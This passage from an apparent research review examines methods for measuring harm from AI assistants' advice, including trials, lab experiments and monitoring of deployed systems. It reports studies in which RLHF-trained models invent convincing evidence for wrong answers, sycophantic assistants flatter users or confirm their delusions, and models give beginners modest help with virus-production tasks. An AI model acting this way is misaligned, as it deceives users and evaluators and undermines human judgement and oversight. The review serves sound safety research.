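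In AISI's trial, where about three-quarters of people said they had followed the advice, incomplete compliance would increase the required sample by about 75%. At Penda's clinics, officers fully followed only 19.5% of the red warnings that experts reviewed. If a warning helped patients only when the officer followed it fully, detecting its effect would take about 26 times as many patients as with full compliance.

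Comparing people who followed the advice with people who didn't would not fix this, because the two groups may have differed from the start. Under certain assumptions, researchers can instead divide the average effect by the share of people who acted because of the advice. If that share is half, an average effect of 0.1 among everyone becomes 0.2 among those people, but the margin of error also doubles, so the trial is no better at detecting harm.

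A health service deciding whether to release an assistant needs to know the average effect on everyone, including people who will ignore it, while a developer deciding whether to fix a dangerous answer needs to know what happens to someone who follows it. A trial result can therefore reassure the health service but be of little use to the developer.

### Harm that comes later

A trial can only count harm that appears before its last questionnaire. BMJ's *ChatGPT is not your doctor, dietitian, or therapist* (2025) discusses a man who ended up in hospital after asking ChatGPT for dietary advice and replacing the salt in his food with sodium bromide. The poisoning took weeks to develop, so a trial whose last questionnaire came soon after the conversation might have recorded that he followed the advice and was healthy.

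Suppose bad financial advice causes serious trouble for 1% of the people who receive it, and the trouble appears at a steady rate over the following year. After three weeks, only about 0.06% of them would be in trouble. If 2,000 people in a trial received the advice, we would expect about one case by then and 20 by the end of the year.

Waiting longer also means losing participants. AISI kept about 95% of its sample for two to three weeks, helped by raising its pay from at least £12 an hour to £18 for the follow-up. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), an observational study, surveyed 1,182 users of the chatbot service Character.AI and tried to reach them again about a year later. Only 439 (37.1%) completed the second survey. At that rate, AISI would have had to recruit about 5,900 people to end up with the 2,190 who completed both of its sessions.

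Recruiting more people does not help if those who come to harm are the least likely to return. If 10% of the 1,182 users had come to serious harm, and 20% of those harmed had returned compared with 39% of everyone else, the follow-up would contain about 24 harmed people among 439, an apparent rate of 5.5%. *Living with AI Companions* used a statistical correction for the people who dropped out. Such corrections are useful, but they depend on assumptions about people whose outcomes nobody observed.

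### Replies that nobody received

AISI's trial had a further limit that a larger sample would not remove. Whenever the model judge flagged a reply as harmful, GPT-4o wrote a new one before the participant saw anything. According to the researchers' later review of the flagged messages, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one potentially harmful reply without this filter.

The well-being scores therefore describe people who used GPT-4o with an extra safety filter, and they can't show what effect the blocked replies would have had. If a blocked reply told someone to stop taking a prescribed medicine, that person never read it, so the data don't show whether they would have stopped or what would have happened if they had. Luettgau and colleagues say that their findings do not show AI advice to be generally safe.

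Removing the filter would have been unethical, and the researchers would have learned very little from it. Even if all 22 people had got worse as a result, the share of participants who got worse would have risen by less than one percentage point. The trial could reliably detect only rises of about five points or more.

The filter may also have missed some harmful replies. No participant reported harmful or distressing content, but someone told the wrong dose in a friendly tone may not recognise the error and may think the advice was excellent.

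The blocked replies could still help to compare versions of the assistant, since the researchers could count them without exposing anyone. Luettgau and colleagues found that instructing GPT-4o to emphasise safety did not reduce harmful replies, and concluded that such instructions have limited impact. That conclusion is too strong for so few cases. If the instructions halved the share of people affected, from 1% to 0.5%, a trial would need about 4,700 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This trial had about 1,000 people with the safety instructions and 1,000 without.

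### What medicine does about rare harm

Medical researchers have the same difficulties with new drugs and use several methods to catch harms that a trial's main result would miss. One is a safety monitoring board, a group of experts who review the data during the trial and can recommend stopping it. *Safety and Tolerability of Lactobacillus reuteri DSM 17938 and Effects on Biomarkers*, a trial of a probiotic, reported to its board after every ten participants. The researchers set limits in advance for 30 people taking the probiotic for 56 days each. The trial would halt for review at 29 cases of fever or three of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

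A board can react quickly to a common harm, but a small trial is unlikely to reveal a rare one, even with a board watching. At the rate the researchers assumed for the general population, the expected number of sepsis cases among the 30 people was about 0.3. Even if the probiotic had made sepsis four times as likely, the chance of reaching three cases would have been only about 15%. Boards also need stricter limits when they look at the data repeatedly, because five looks at the usual 5% level would give a false alarm about 14% of the time.

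In a trial of an AI assistant, a board could watch for emergency admissions, suicide attempts or large financial losses in each group. The board would be most useful if the researchers contacted participants more often than AISI did, because it can't act on harm that nobody reports until the trial is over.

Researchers can also record near misses, which are errors that could have caused harm but didn't. A nurse who notices a wrong dose before giving it has prevented an injury, and the hospital can still learn from the mistake. AISI's blocked replies are near misses too. They are common enough to measure, since 22 cases among 2,302 people give an estimate of 0.96%, with a 95% interval of about 0.6% to 1.4%. To turn this into an estimate of harm, the researchers would need two more numbers:

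Risk of harm = chance of a harmful reply × chance that the person follows it × chance that following it causes harm

If 1% of people received a harmful reply, half of them followed it and a tenth of those who followed it came to harm, the risk would be 5 in 10,000. The half and the tenth are invented. We can't estimate them from AISI's trial, because almost all the advice that people followed was safe, and they might be more suspicious of harmful advice.

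Developers can study the first number without participants, because they can ask a model as many questions as their budget allows. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) tests a model on 1,000 queries and measures how likely the riskiest ones are to produce a bad output. It then uses the trend from the top 1% of queries to the top 0.1% to predict how likely the worst query among 100,000 is to produce one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also proposes an efficient way to estimate the probability of harmful outputs. These methods are needed because, according to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), generating outputs and counting the bad ones is not feasible for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

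The test queries limit what such forecasts can detect. If nobody thinks to include a question about replacing table salt, the forecast may miss that danger.

The remaining method is to keep monitoring a product after release, when far more people use it. *Safety and Effectiveness of Motherwort Injection for Hemostasis and Menstrual Regulation* describes a plan to follow patients who receive a herbal injection. An earlier study had found adverse reactions in 0.079% of patients, so following about 3,800 people would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one reaction. The researchers planned to enrol 20,000, and so expect about 16 cases, because they also wanted to estimate the rate more precisely and find out who was most at risk.

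Doctors and patients send in most reports of side effects voluntarily, and nobody knows how many cases go unreported. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* says that regulatory guidance therefore advises against using these reports to calculate how common a side effect is. If the trials found no cases, the guidance advises companies to use the rule of three instead. This rule gives a side effect that never appeared among 300 trial participants an upper limit of 1 in 100, even if it actually affects one patient in a million.

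Developers of AI assistants have an advantage here, because they know how many people use their product and can search the conversations for dangerous advice. But they usually see only the conversation, whereas a drug company can ask a hospital what happened to a patient. If a user reads a harmful reply and never comes back, the developer can't tell whether the user ignored it or ended up in hospital.

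## Experiments designed to measure harm

A trial of typical users has to be very large to detect a rare harm. A smaller experiment can reveal more if researchers choose a situation where harm is likely and measure it directly. They might ask doctors to rate how dangerous a participant's decision would be, or test what students can do after the assistant is taken away. Researchers have done this for several kinds of harm, and they usually also measured ordinary success, such as task completion or user satisfaction. The more harmful assistant often scored as well as the alternative on the ordinary measure, or better.

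### Decisions that could injure a patient

In *Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information*, Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues (2018) had people ask the voice assistants Siri, Alexa and Google Assistant medical questions. The technology is much older than today's chatbots, so the error rates are out of date, but the method would work with any assistant.

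Each of the 54 participants received three problems per assistant, two about medicines and one about an emergency. One problem was to choose a headache remedy for someone with asthma and a nut allergy who took a blood thinner. Participants read each problem, handed it back, and then questioned the assistant in their own words for up to five minutes. The researchers then asked them what they would do next. An internist and a pharmacist rated every potentially harmful action on a scale from 0 (no harm) to 4 (death), assuming the worst case.

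Participants gave up or ran out of time in 226 of the 394 tasks. They chose an action in the other 168, and 49 of those actions could have harmed the patient, including 27 that could have been fatal. One participant told Siri about taking OxyContin, a strong opioid, for chronic back pain and asked how many drinks would be all right that night. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m., which the participant took to mean that drinking was fine until then.

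| Assistant | Tasks | Participant chose an action | Action could have caused harm | Action could have caused death | Median satisfaction (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siri | 129 | 100 | 27 | 18 | 6 |
| Google Assistant | 129 | 57 | 20 | 7 | 4 |
| Alexa | 136 | 11 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Participants completed the most tasks with Siri, liked and trusted it most, and said they were most likely to follow its recommendations. They also chose the most dangerous actions with it. A company that measured only completed tasks and satisfaction would have missed this danger.

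But counting harmful actions doesn't give a fair ranking either. Alexa's total is low mainly because it rarely gave people an answer they could use. Of the actions people chose, 35% were potentially harmful with Google Assistant, 27% with Siri and 18% with Alexa, though Alexa's figure comes from only 11 actions. Siri's users also chose the most harmless actions, 73 compared with 37 for Google Assistant and 9 for Alexa.

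In one emergency scenario, a friend at dinner had trouble breathing and her face looked puffy. The count of harmful actions did not include participants who gave up after five minutes without a useful answer from Alexa, although in real life the friend might have died. Evaluators therefore need to rate inaction too, at least in emergencies.

Rating severity distinguishes more harmful decisions from less harmful ones, whereas Bean and colleagues' accuracy scores counted every wrong decision equally. However, Bickmore and colleagues had no control group, so participants might have made equally dangerous choices with a search engine or no help. The 27 potentially fatal actions are also not an estimate of how many patients would die, because the ratings describe the worst case.

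The researchers examined 44 of the harmful cases in detail. In the most common pattern, seen in nine cases, the participant left out part of the problem and the assistant correctly answered the incomplete question. An expert who saw only the question and answer would have found nothing wrong, because detecting the harm required knowing the patient's full situation and what the participant decided.

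Researchers can also use the same measure to compare remedies. In *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants*, Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary (2021) used problems for which assistants had already given dangerous recommendations. They randomly added a disclaimer or a paraphrase of the user's question to the answers, and again asked people what they would do.

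### Wrong answers that people believe

Siri's users trusted it most, and trust is a problem only if people can't tell when an answer is wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether a common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes wrong answers harder to spot. In RLHF, people judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the developer trains the first model to get high scores from the second. The risk is that the first model can raise its score by making wrong answers sound right, as well as by giving correct ones.

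In the main task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In a second task, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests on it. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could count how often evaluators accepted a wrong one. They compared the same model before and after training, using only cases that both versions got wrong.

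| Task and source of the training scores | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, scored by people's general preferences between chatbots | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, scored by people's judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, scored by two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

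The models' answers were rarely more correct after training, but approval rose in every row of the table, so a developer who tracked only approval would have reported progress each time.

Before training, the model's invented evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and its arguments could start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After training, its invented evidence was more convincing and included statistics, and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. The evaluators used the full three minutes with both versions, so they hadn't become lazier. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for being correct instead, it became more accurate and misled people far less often. This suggests that the approval scores, rather than training in general, caused the problem.

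The result for programs is less surprising than the result for questions. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgments of programs to train on, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, which resembled the tests evaluators tended to write. This training would probably make a model better at passing easy tests. The models were also small by current standards, so the percentages don't measure how often today's assistants mislead people.

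Evaluators had three minutes, too little time to read a long passage, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument. This made them poor judges of reading comprehension but put them in much the same position as a patient who can't personally check what an assistant says about a drug. Unlike the evaluators, though, the patient can ask a pharmacist.

AISI's trial of GPT-4o could not measure misplaced confidence in this way, because almost all of the advice was safe.

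### Advice about someone who isn't in the conversation

People may be happy with advice that harms somebody else. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, looked for this in advice about personal conflicts. They first tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users had judged each of these posters to be at fault, but on average the models' advice sided with the poster in 51% of cases.

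They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either backed them or said they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds of messages. According to the instructions in a preprint of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one version of the model had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other had to treat them as the opposite.

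Participants rated the quality of the advice and said whether they would use the assistant again, as in a satisfaction survey. Cheng and colleagues also asked them whether they had been in the right, and whether they should apologise, do something to make things better or change something about themselves. The researchers combined the last three answers into a score for willingness to make amends.

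After discussing their own conflicts, people with the approving assistant rated its responses 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale than people with the disapproving one rated theirs. They were also more willing to use it again. But they felt 1.03 points more in the right and were 0.49 points less willing to make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where willingness to make amends was 1.0 to 1.3 points lower. A developer choosing between the two assistants by ratings and repeat use would have picked the approving one.

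Participants in the imagined disputes also wrote a message to the other person. About 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. Writing a message is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, although nobody received the messages.

In one experiment, telling people that advice came from an AI did not protect them from its influence. Participants who believed a person had written the reply trusted it more than those who thought it came from an AI, but both groups were influenced to about the same extent. A warning label might therefore make users more suspicious of an assistant without making them any more likely to apologise.

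Whether less willingness to apologise is a harm depends on who was in the wrong. Suppose a woman stops lending money to her brother after he has twice failed to pay her back. If the assistant says she did nothing wrong and she decides not to apologise, her lower score would count towards the harm measured in the third experiment, even though the advice may have been good. For the imagined disputes, other readers had judged who was in the wrong, although they had heard only one side. The third experiment is more realistic, but its measure of harm is weaker because it lacks such a judgement.

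The comparison with a disapproving assistant also makes it hard to say how much of the difference came from flattery. Some people may have become more apologetic than usual because a chatbot told them that their behaviour was morally unacceptable. A group with a neutral assistant, or with none, would help separate the two effects. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group, and say that people often took neutral replies as approval. They also checked that their approving assistant sided with users about as often as ordinary commercial models.

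Nobody asked the other people in these conflicts what happened next. Some participants may have apologised a week later despite what they told the researchers, and others may have meant to apologise but never did. A participant's brother, for example, could say whether she had got in touch, but he would have to agree to take part, and asking him might restart the argument.

### Better work and less learning

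Schoolwork is a good place to look for delayed harm, because a teacher can take the assistant away and test the students. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) did this with mathematics students in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the experiment took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes. Over four 90-minute sessions, some students practised with GPT-4 as an ordinary chatbot, others used a tutor version that gave hints instead of answers, and the rest had neither.

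Students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than students without AI, according to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*, but scored 17% lower than them on a later test taken without the chatbot. Students with the tutor solved 127% more practice problems, and their test scores were no different from those of students who had practised without AI.

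If students working alone solved 30 of 100 practice problems, those with the chatbot would have solved about 44 and those with the tutor about 68. On the test, for every 30 marks that the students without AI earned, the chatbot group earned about 25 and the tutor group about 30. The practice scores were therefore misleading about both versions, since the chatbot harmed learning and the tutor had no measurable effect on it.

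Asking the students how much they had learned would not have revealed the harm. Knowledge at Wharton reports that those who used AI, including the high achievers, were too optimistic about their learning. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, suggests that students used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch" while practising. If so, they may have mistaken the chatbot's ability for their own.

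Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar pattern among programmers learning a new tool. They asked 52 people to complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Half had access to an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution if asked. Everyone had up to 35 minutes, with instructions to work as fast as possible, and then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

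The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, but the difference was not statistically significant. The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others. Measuring only speed would have missed this gap and made the assistant look harmless, perhaps even slightly useful.

The gap of 17 percentage points is a quarter of the other group's score, so it is larger than the 17% drop in the school experiment. It is also less certain, with a margin of error of roughly 13 points either way, because each group had only 26 people. The instruction to hurry may have widened the gap by giving people with AI a reason to accept its code without studying it.

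Some people learned a good deal with the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of every session and identified six ways of using it. Average quiz scores ranged from 65% to 86% for the three in which people did more of the thinking themselves, for example by asking for explanations, and from 24% to 39% for the other three. This doesn't prove that asking for explanations helps, because participants chose how to use the assistant, and the more curious ones may have learned more anyway. Testing this would require an experiment that assigns people to each way of working.

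The Next Web's *Never-skilling* takes the results as evidence that beginners who rely on AI may never acquire a skill, as opposed to experts who lose one. It describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years. The experiment shows how AI affected people learning an unfamiliar tool, most of whom already knew how to program, so it can't show whether a beginner would fail to become a programmer. The quiz came right after the tasks, so we don't know how much either group remembered a month later.

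One objection is that a worse score without AI does no harm if people will always have AI, just as few people mind being slower at long division than their grandparents were. This has some force for skills that an assistant replaces reliably, but little for skills that people need to check the assistant. Shen and Tamkin partly anticipated the objection by leaving out questions on writing code, where an assistant can easily correct small slips. They tested whether people could find errors, read code and understand the main ideas, which someone has to do when the assistant is wrong. The largest gap was in finding errors.

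A more practical test is to have people repair a fault without the AI's help. In *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026), novices had 90 minutes to build a course-booking application. The researchers then switched off the AI, put a fault in the code and gave participants 30 minutes to repair it. Everyone in two of the groups had built a working booking system, so the repair task could distinguish those groups but a plain success measure could not.

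*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) compares how well programmers understand code they wrote themselves, code they produced with a language model and code they have never seen. If they understood the code produced with a model no better than the unseen code, they would have learned almost nothing by producing it. Participants also rate their own understanding, so the researchers can check for misplaced confidence.

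*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that controlled studies can measure whether people acquire a skill, but not across the millions who use AI. Usage records cover far more people, but show only what they did with the assistant, not what they could do without it. Controlled studies also face an ethical limit, because the Turkish students who learned less did so in their real mathematics course. Researchers who now expect such a loss would need to offer extra lessons afterwards.

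### When the user's success is the harm

In all these experiments, helping users complete their tasks was good, even if it had a hidden drawback. For some tasks, such as producing a dangerous virus, helping users succeed is harmful. Accurate answers and more completed tasks, the usual signs of a good product, would then be signs of danger, and the most dangerous answers would score highest on a rubric that rewarded correctness and completeness.

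*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial that tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks. One group could use the internet, with AI models blocked. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The researchers who judged each task did not know which group a participant was in.

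The main measure was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with a language model did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

This result does not show that the models were safe, because so few people succeeded that the comparison is very imprecise. The results are compatible with the models cutting the success rate to a quarter of the internet group's or raising it to more than two and a half times that rate. With groups this small, the trial could reliably have detected an increase only if the rate had about tripled. In a trial of a new medicine, an inconclusive result leaves the burden of proof on the company that wants to sell it. When a trial measures harm, treating an inconclusive result as reassurance shifts that burden to the people who are worried.

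The trial's more detailed measures do suggest that the models helped somewhat. The group with models succeeded more often at four of the five tasks, although none of the differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues also divided the later tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of them, more people in the group with models completed the step. Combining all the tasks, they estimated that a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned comparison.

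Over the eight weeks of the trial, participants without a model became more convinced that one would have helped them, while those with a model became less convinced that it had. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Hong and colleagues note that models do very well on written biology tests, in some cases better than experts. Those scores greatly overstated how much the models would help a beginner in the laboratory. Bean and colleagues found a similar gap between what a chatbot knew and what its users achieved. Their result was disappointing, whereas this one is reassuring because the experiment was designed to measure harm.

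The trial used models from mid-2025, so it doesn't show how much help a beginner would get from the models of late 2026. Most participants were undergraduates who had signed up for a study. Someone who intended harm might be more determined and have longer than eight weeks, but might not have a laboratory. The average beginner may also be the wrong person to study, because one unusually capable user could do more damage than many who give up.

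Researchers can't tell from task performance alone whether a model's help is harmful. A model that made laboratory work 1.4 times as likely to succeed would be welcome in a university course. Whether the same help is dangerous depends on who receives it and what they want to do, and a user's messages may not reveal either.

### Choosing whom to observe

Researchers could easily add some of these measures to an ordinary field trial. AISI contacted its participants again after two to three weeks, so it could have asked those who had discussed a quarrel whether they had since apologised. Researchers testing financial advice could end the trial by asking participants to compare two loans without the assistant. Other measures need people whom user studies don't usually reach, such as the brother a user has quarrelled with or a panel of clinicians. For the most dangerous tasks, researchers can't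 let the harm happen in order to measure it, so they have to measure how far users get with a safer substitute task.

An added measure also detects only the harm researchers thought of. The mathematics test could not have shown whether students had stopped asking their classmates for help, and an apology score does not show whether someone took too much ibuprofen.

| Harm | Experiment | Added measure | Who must be observed |
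|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous action | Bickmore and colleagues | Clinicians' ratings of what the user would do | Users when they decide what to do, including those who give up |
| Misplaced confidence | Wen and colleagues | How often people accept answers known to be wrong | People judging answers that researchers can check |
| Harm to other people | Cheng and colleagues | Willingness to apologise and make amends | The user and, ideally, the other person in the conflict |
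| Loss of skill | Bastani and colleagues; Shen and Tamkin | A test without the assistant | The same users after the assistant is gone, and a group that never had it |
| Success at a dangerous task | Hong and colleagues | Progress on a safer substitute for the task | Users with and without the assistant, especially the most capable |

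## Observation of deployed assistants and reports of harm

Real use can reveal harms that no experiment was designed to measure, because millions of people ask assistants about problems that researchers would not have thought to test. The companies that run assistants can compare versions on live users and analyse conversations, while outsiders mostly have to rely on surveys, court cases and the press.

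### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. The update had done well on nearly every test before release, but OpenAI withdrew it within days.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company tests an update. It runs the model on fixed sets of questions about maths, coding, chat and personality, and on safety tests, which at the time focused mostly on malicious users. Experienced staff also try the model out in "vibe checks". OpenAI then gives the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and looks at how often they press thumbs up or thumbs down, which of two replies they prefer and how they use the product.

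The scores on the fixed questions generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but nobody had specifically asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-release test for it either, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company relied on the users' approval over the testers' impressions, a choice it later called "the wrong call".

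OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode. By Sunday, early use and feedback had convinced the company that something was wrong. The model was validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

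OpenAI traces the problem to training, in what it calls an early assessment. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, and one of them used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The ratings probably made this worse, because users can favour agreeable replies. Neither account includes the test scores or the size of the A/B test.

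The A/B test had a comparison group, which many studies of advice lack, but its outcome measure was poor. OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up ratings and then tested it partly by counting them. This resembles the "closed circle" that Belz criticised in 2009. A larger test could have produced the same wrong result with less statistical uncertainty.

User approval is a reasonable substitute for an outcome when users can tell whether they got what they needed, such as a washing machine that drains again. It is less reliable when users rate advice before they know its results, as when an assistant has just encouraged someone to send an angry resignation letter and their manager hasn't read it yet. In experiments on personal conflicts, Cheng and colleagues also found that people preferred the assistant that took their side.

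OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems of behaviour and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when an A/B test looks good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. In October 2025, it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) mentions new tests that simulate long mental health conversations. These changes should catch more bad replies before release, but they still assess the assistant's text rather than what happens to the person who reads it.

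### Lost judgement in conversations with Claude

Conversation logs record what the user asked and sometimes what they did next, which a rating does not. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week of December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, with value judgements that were not really their own, or acting against their values. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

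A log rarely reveals someone's values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for these harms. One Claude model removed conversations where the question hardly arose, such as purely technical work. A stronger one, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Anthropic gives approximate rates for each level:

| Potential harm | Mild | Moderate | Severe | What counts as severe |
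|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | The assistant confirms a delusion or invents information |
| Distorted value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the assistant |
| Distorted actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

These averages understate the rates for advice, because about 40% of the conversations involved software development, where the risk was very low. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three harms. Anthropic's own summary gives this figure as about 9.5%.

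Assistants most often distorted users' beliefs by agreeing with what the users already thought. Some users described ordinary events, such as a technical glitch, as proof that someone was persecuting them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". It rarely made up facts outright, so an evaluator who checked only for invented facts would miss most of these cases.

Sharma and colleagues found that more than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of the human rating. This is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels. A judge that rated every conversation "mild" would be within one level of the human rating on all but the severe ones. They also warn against treating the rates as precise.

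A high rating also doesn't show that anything went wrong. Suppose a man who finds writing difficult asks for a complete message ending a relationship and sends it unchanged. The analysis could count this as potential for distorted action, even if the message expresses exactly what he meant.

The researchers therefore also looked for signs that the harm had happened. They found people apparently adopting or acting on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, and people regretting actions they had left to Claude in 0.018%. Some had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then returned to say things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets a message may never tell the assistant. The researchers also examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't see whether a user came back later in a new one.

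### A thumbs up after bad advice

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms.

Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't theirs. They stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs, probably because those users didn't know the beliefs were false.

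This matters for OpenAI's plan, after the April update, to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Measuring satisfaction later could help detect a message that someone regrets the next morning, but it would be much less useful for someone who still believes, a month later, that their colleagues are spying on them.

The people who rate conversations are not typical users, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious reply. Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a model trained to predict people's preferences would favour harmful replies. They wrote 360 prompts to invite such replies, generated 32 answers to each and had the preference model choose among them. The chosen answers were neither much more nor much less harmful than the answers in general, so training on preferences doesn't always make an assistant worse.

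The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose during the year, sharply around June 2025. Claude may have become more agreeable, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Users may also have had fewer simple failures to complain about, which would make the remaining conversations a larger share of the total. The researchers could not tell these explanations apart.

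### Signs of crisis among ChatGPT users

OpenAI has published estimates of how many of its users show signs of serious distress. They come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The last column applies them to 800 million weekly users, about the number ChatGPT had that October:

| Possible sign | Users in a given week | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
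| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The groups overlap, so the numbers can't be added together. The numbers are also weekly, so the yearly share of people showing signs of suicidal planning could be anywhere from 0.15%, if it was the same people every week, to 7.8%, if it was different people each week.

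OpenAI warns that small changes in how it measures such rare events can greatly change the results. If its system wrongly flagged one user in 2,000 for psychosis or mania, those mistakes would make up about 70% of the 0.07%. The system will also miss people who hide their distress.

Even perfect estimates would describe only what people bring to ChatGPT. Someone who writes about suicide may have had suicidal thoughts for years, and the conversation may have helped, harmed or made no difference. To find out, researchers would need to know how the person was afterwards and how similar people fared without such a conversation.

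OpenAI also reported that an update to GPT-5 had reduced undesirable replies in these areas by 65% to 80%, a measure of the text rather than its effects on users. Clinicians who judged replies to especially difficult conversations found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. They agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. If chance would produce 50% agreement, that corresponds to a kappa of only 0.42 to 0.54.

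OpenAI's February 2026 update gave no new estimates of how common these signs were. In October 2026, the company published its first report on teenagers. They used ChatGPT for an average of under 15 minutes a day, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The low average does not rule out harm to those heavier users.

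OpenAI also reported that the teenagers took a break or stopped within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared. But a conversation long enough to trigger a reminder may be about to end anyway. OpenAI could measure how much the reminder helps by randomly withholding it from some conversations.

On the same day, the non-profit Common Sense Media published a test of the teenage version of ChatGPT, using more than a dozen accounts it had created. The chatbot did not reliably suggest a crisis line or professional help, and alerts about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders often reached parents late or not at all. OpenAI replied that much of the testing may have taken place before the parental controls were fully active. Common Sense Media said that some accounts had been linked long enough for the controls to take effect, and that none had produced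 timely alerts. Such a test can reveal a fault without putting a child at risk, but a dozen or so test accounts can't show how often real families encounter it.

### Asking the users

Unlike the logs, surveys can reach people who have stopped using an assistant or never started. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025. Of those who used chatbots at least weekly, 31% sometimes used them for personal or emotional support, such as talking through problems or getting help with decisions.

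Between 63% and 70% of respondents trusted chatbots at least somewhat for accurate information on subjects such as health and law, compared with 38% for personal relationships. Enock and Margetts did not test whether that trust was justified or ask what happened to people who acted on the advice. They recruited participants online, and 89% rated their digital skills as good or very good, so people who struggle with technology may have been under-represented.

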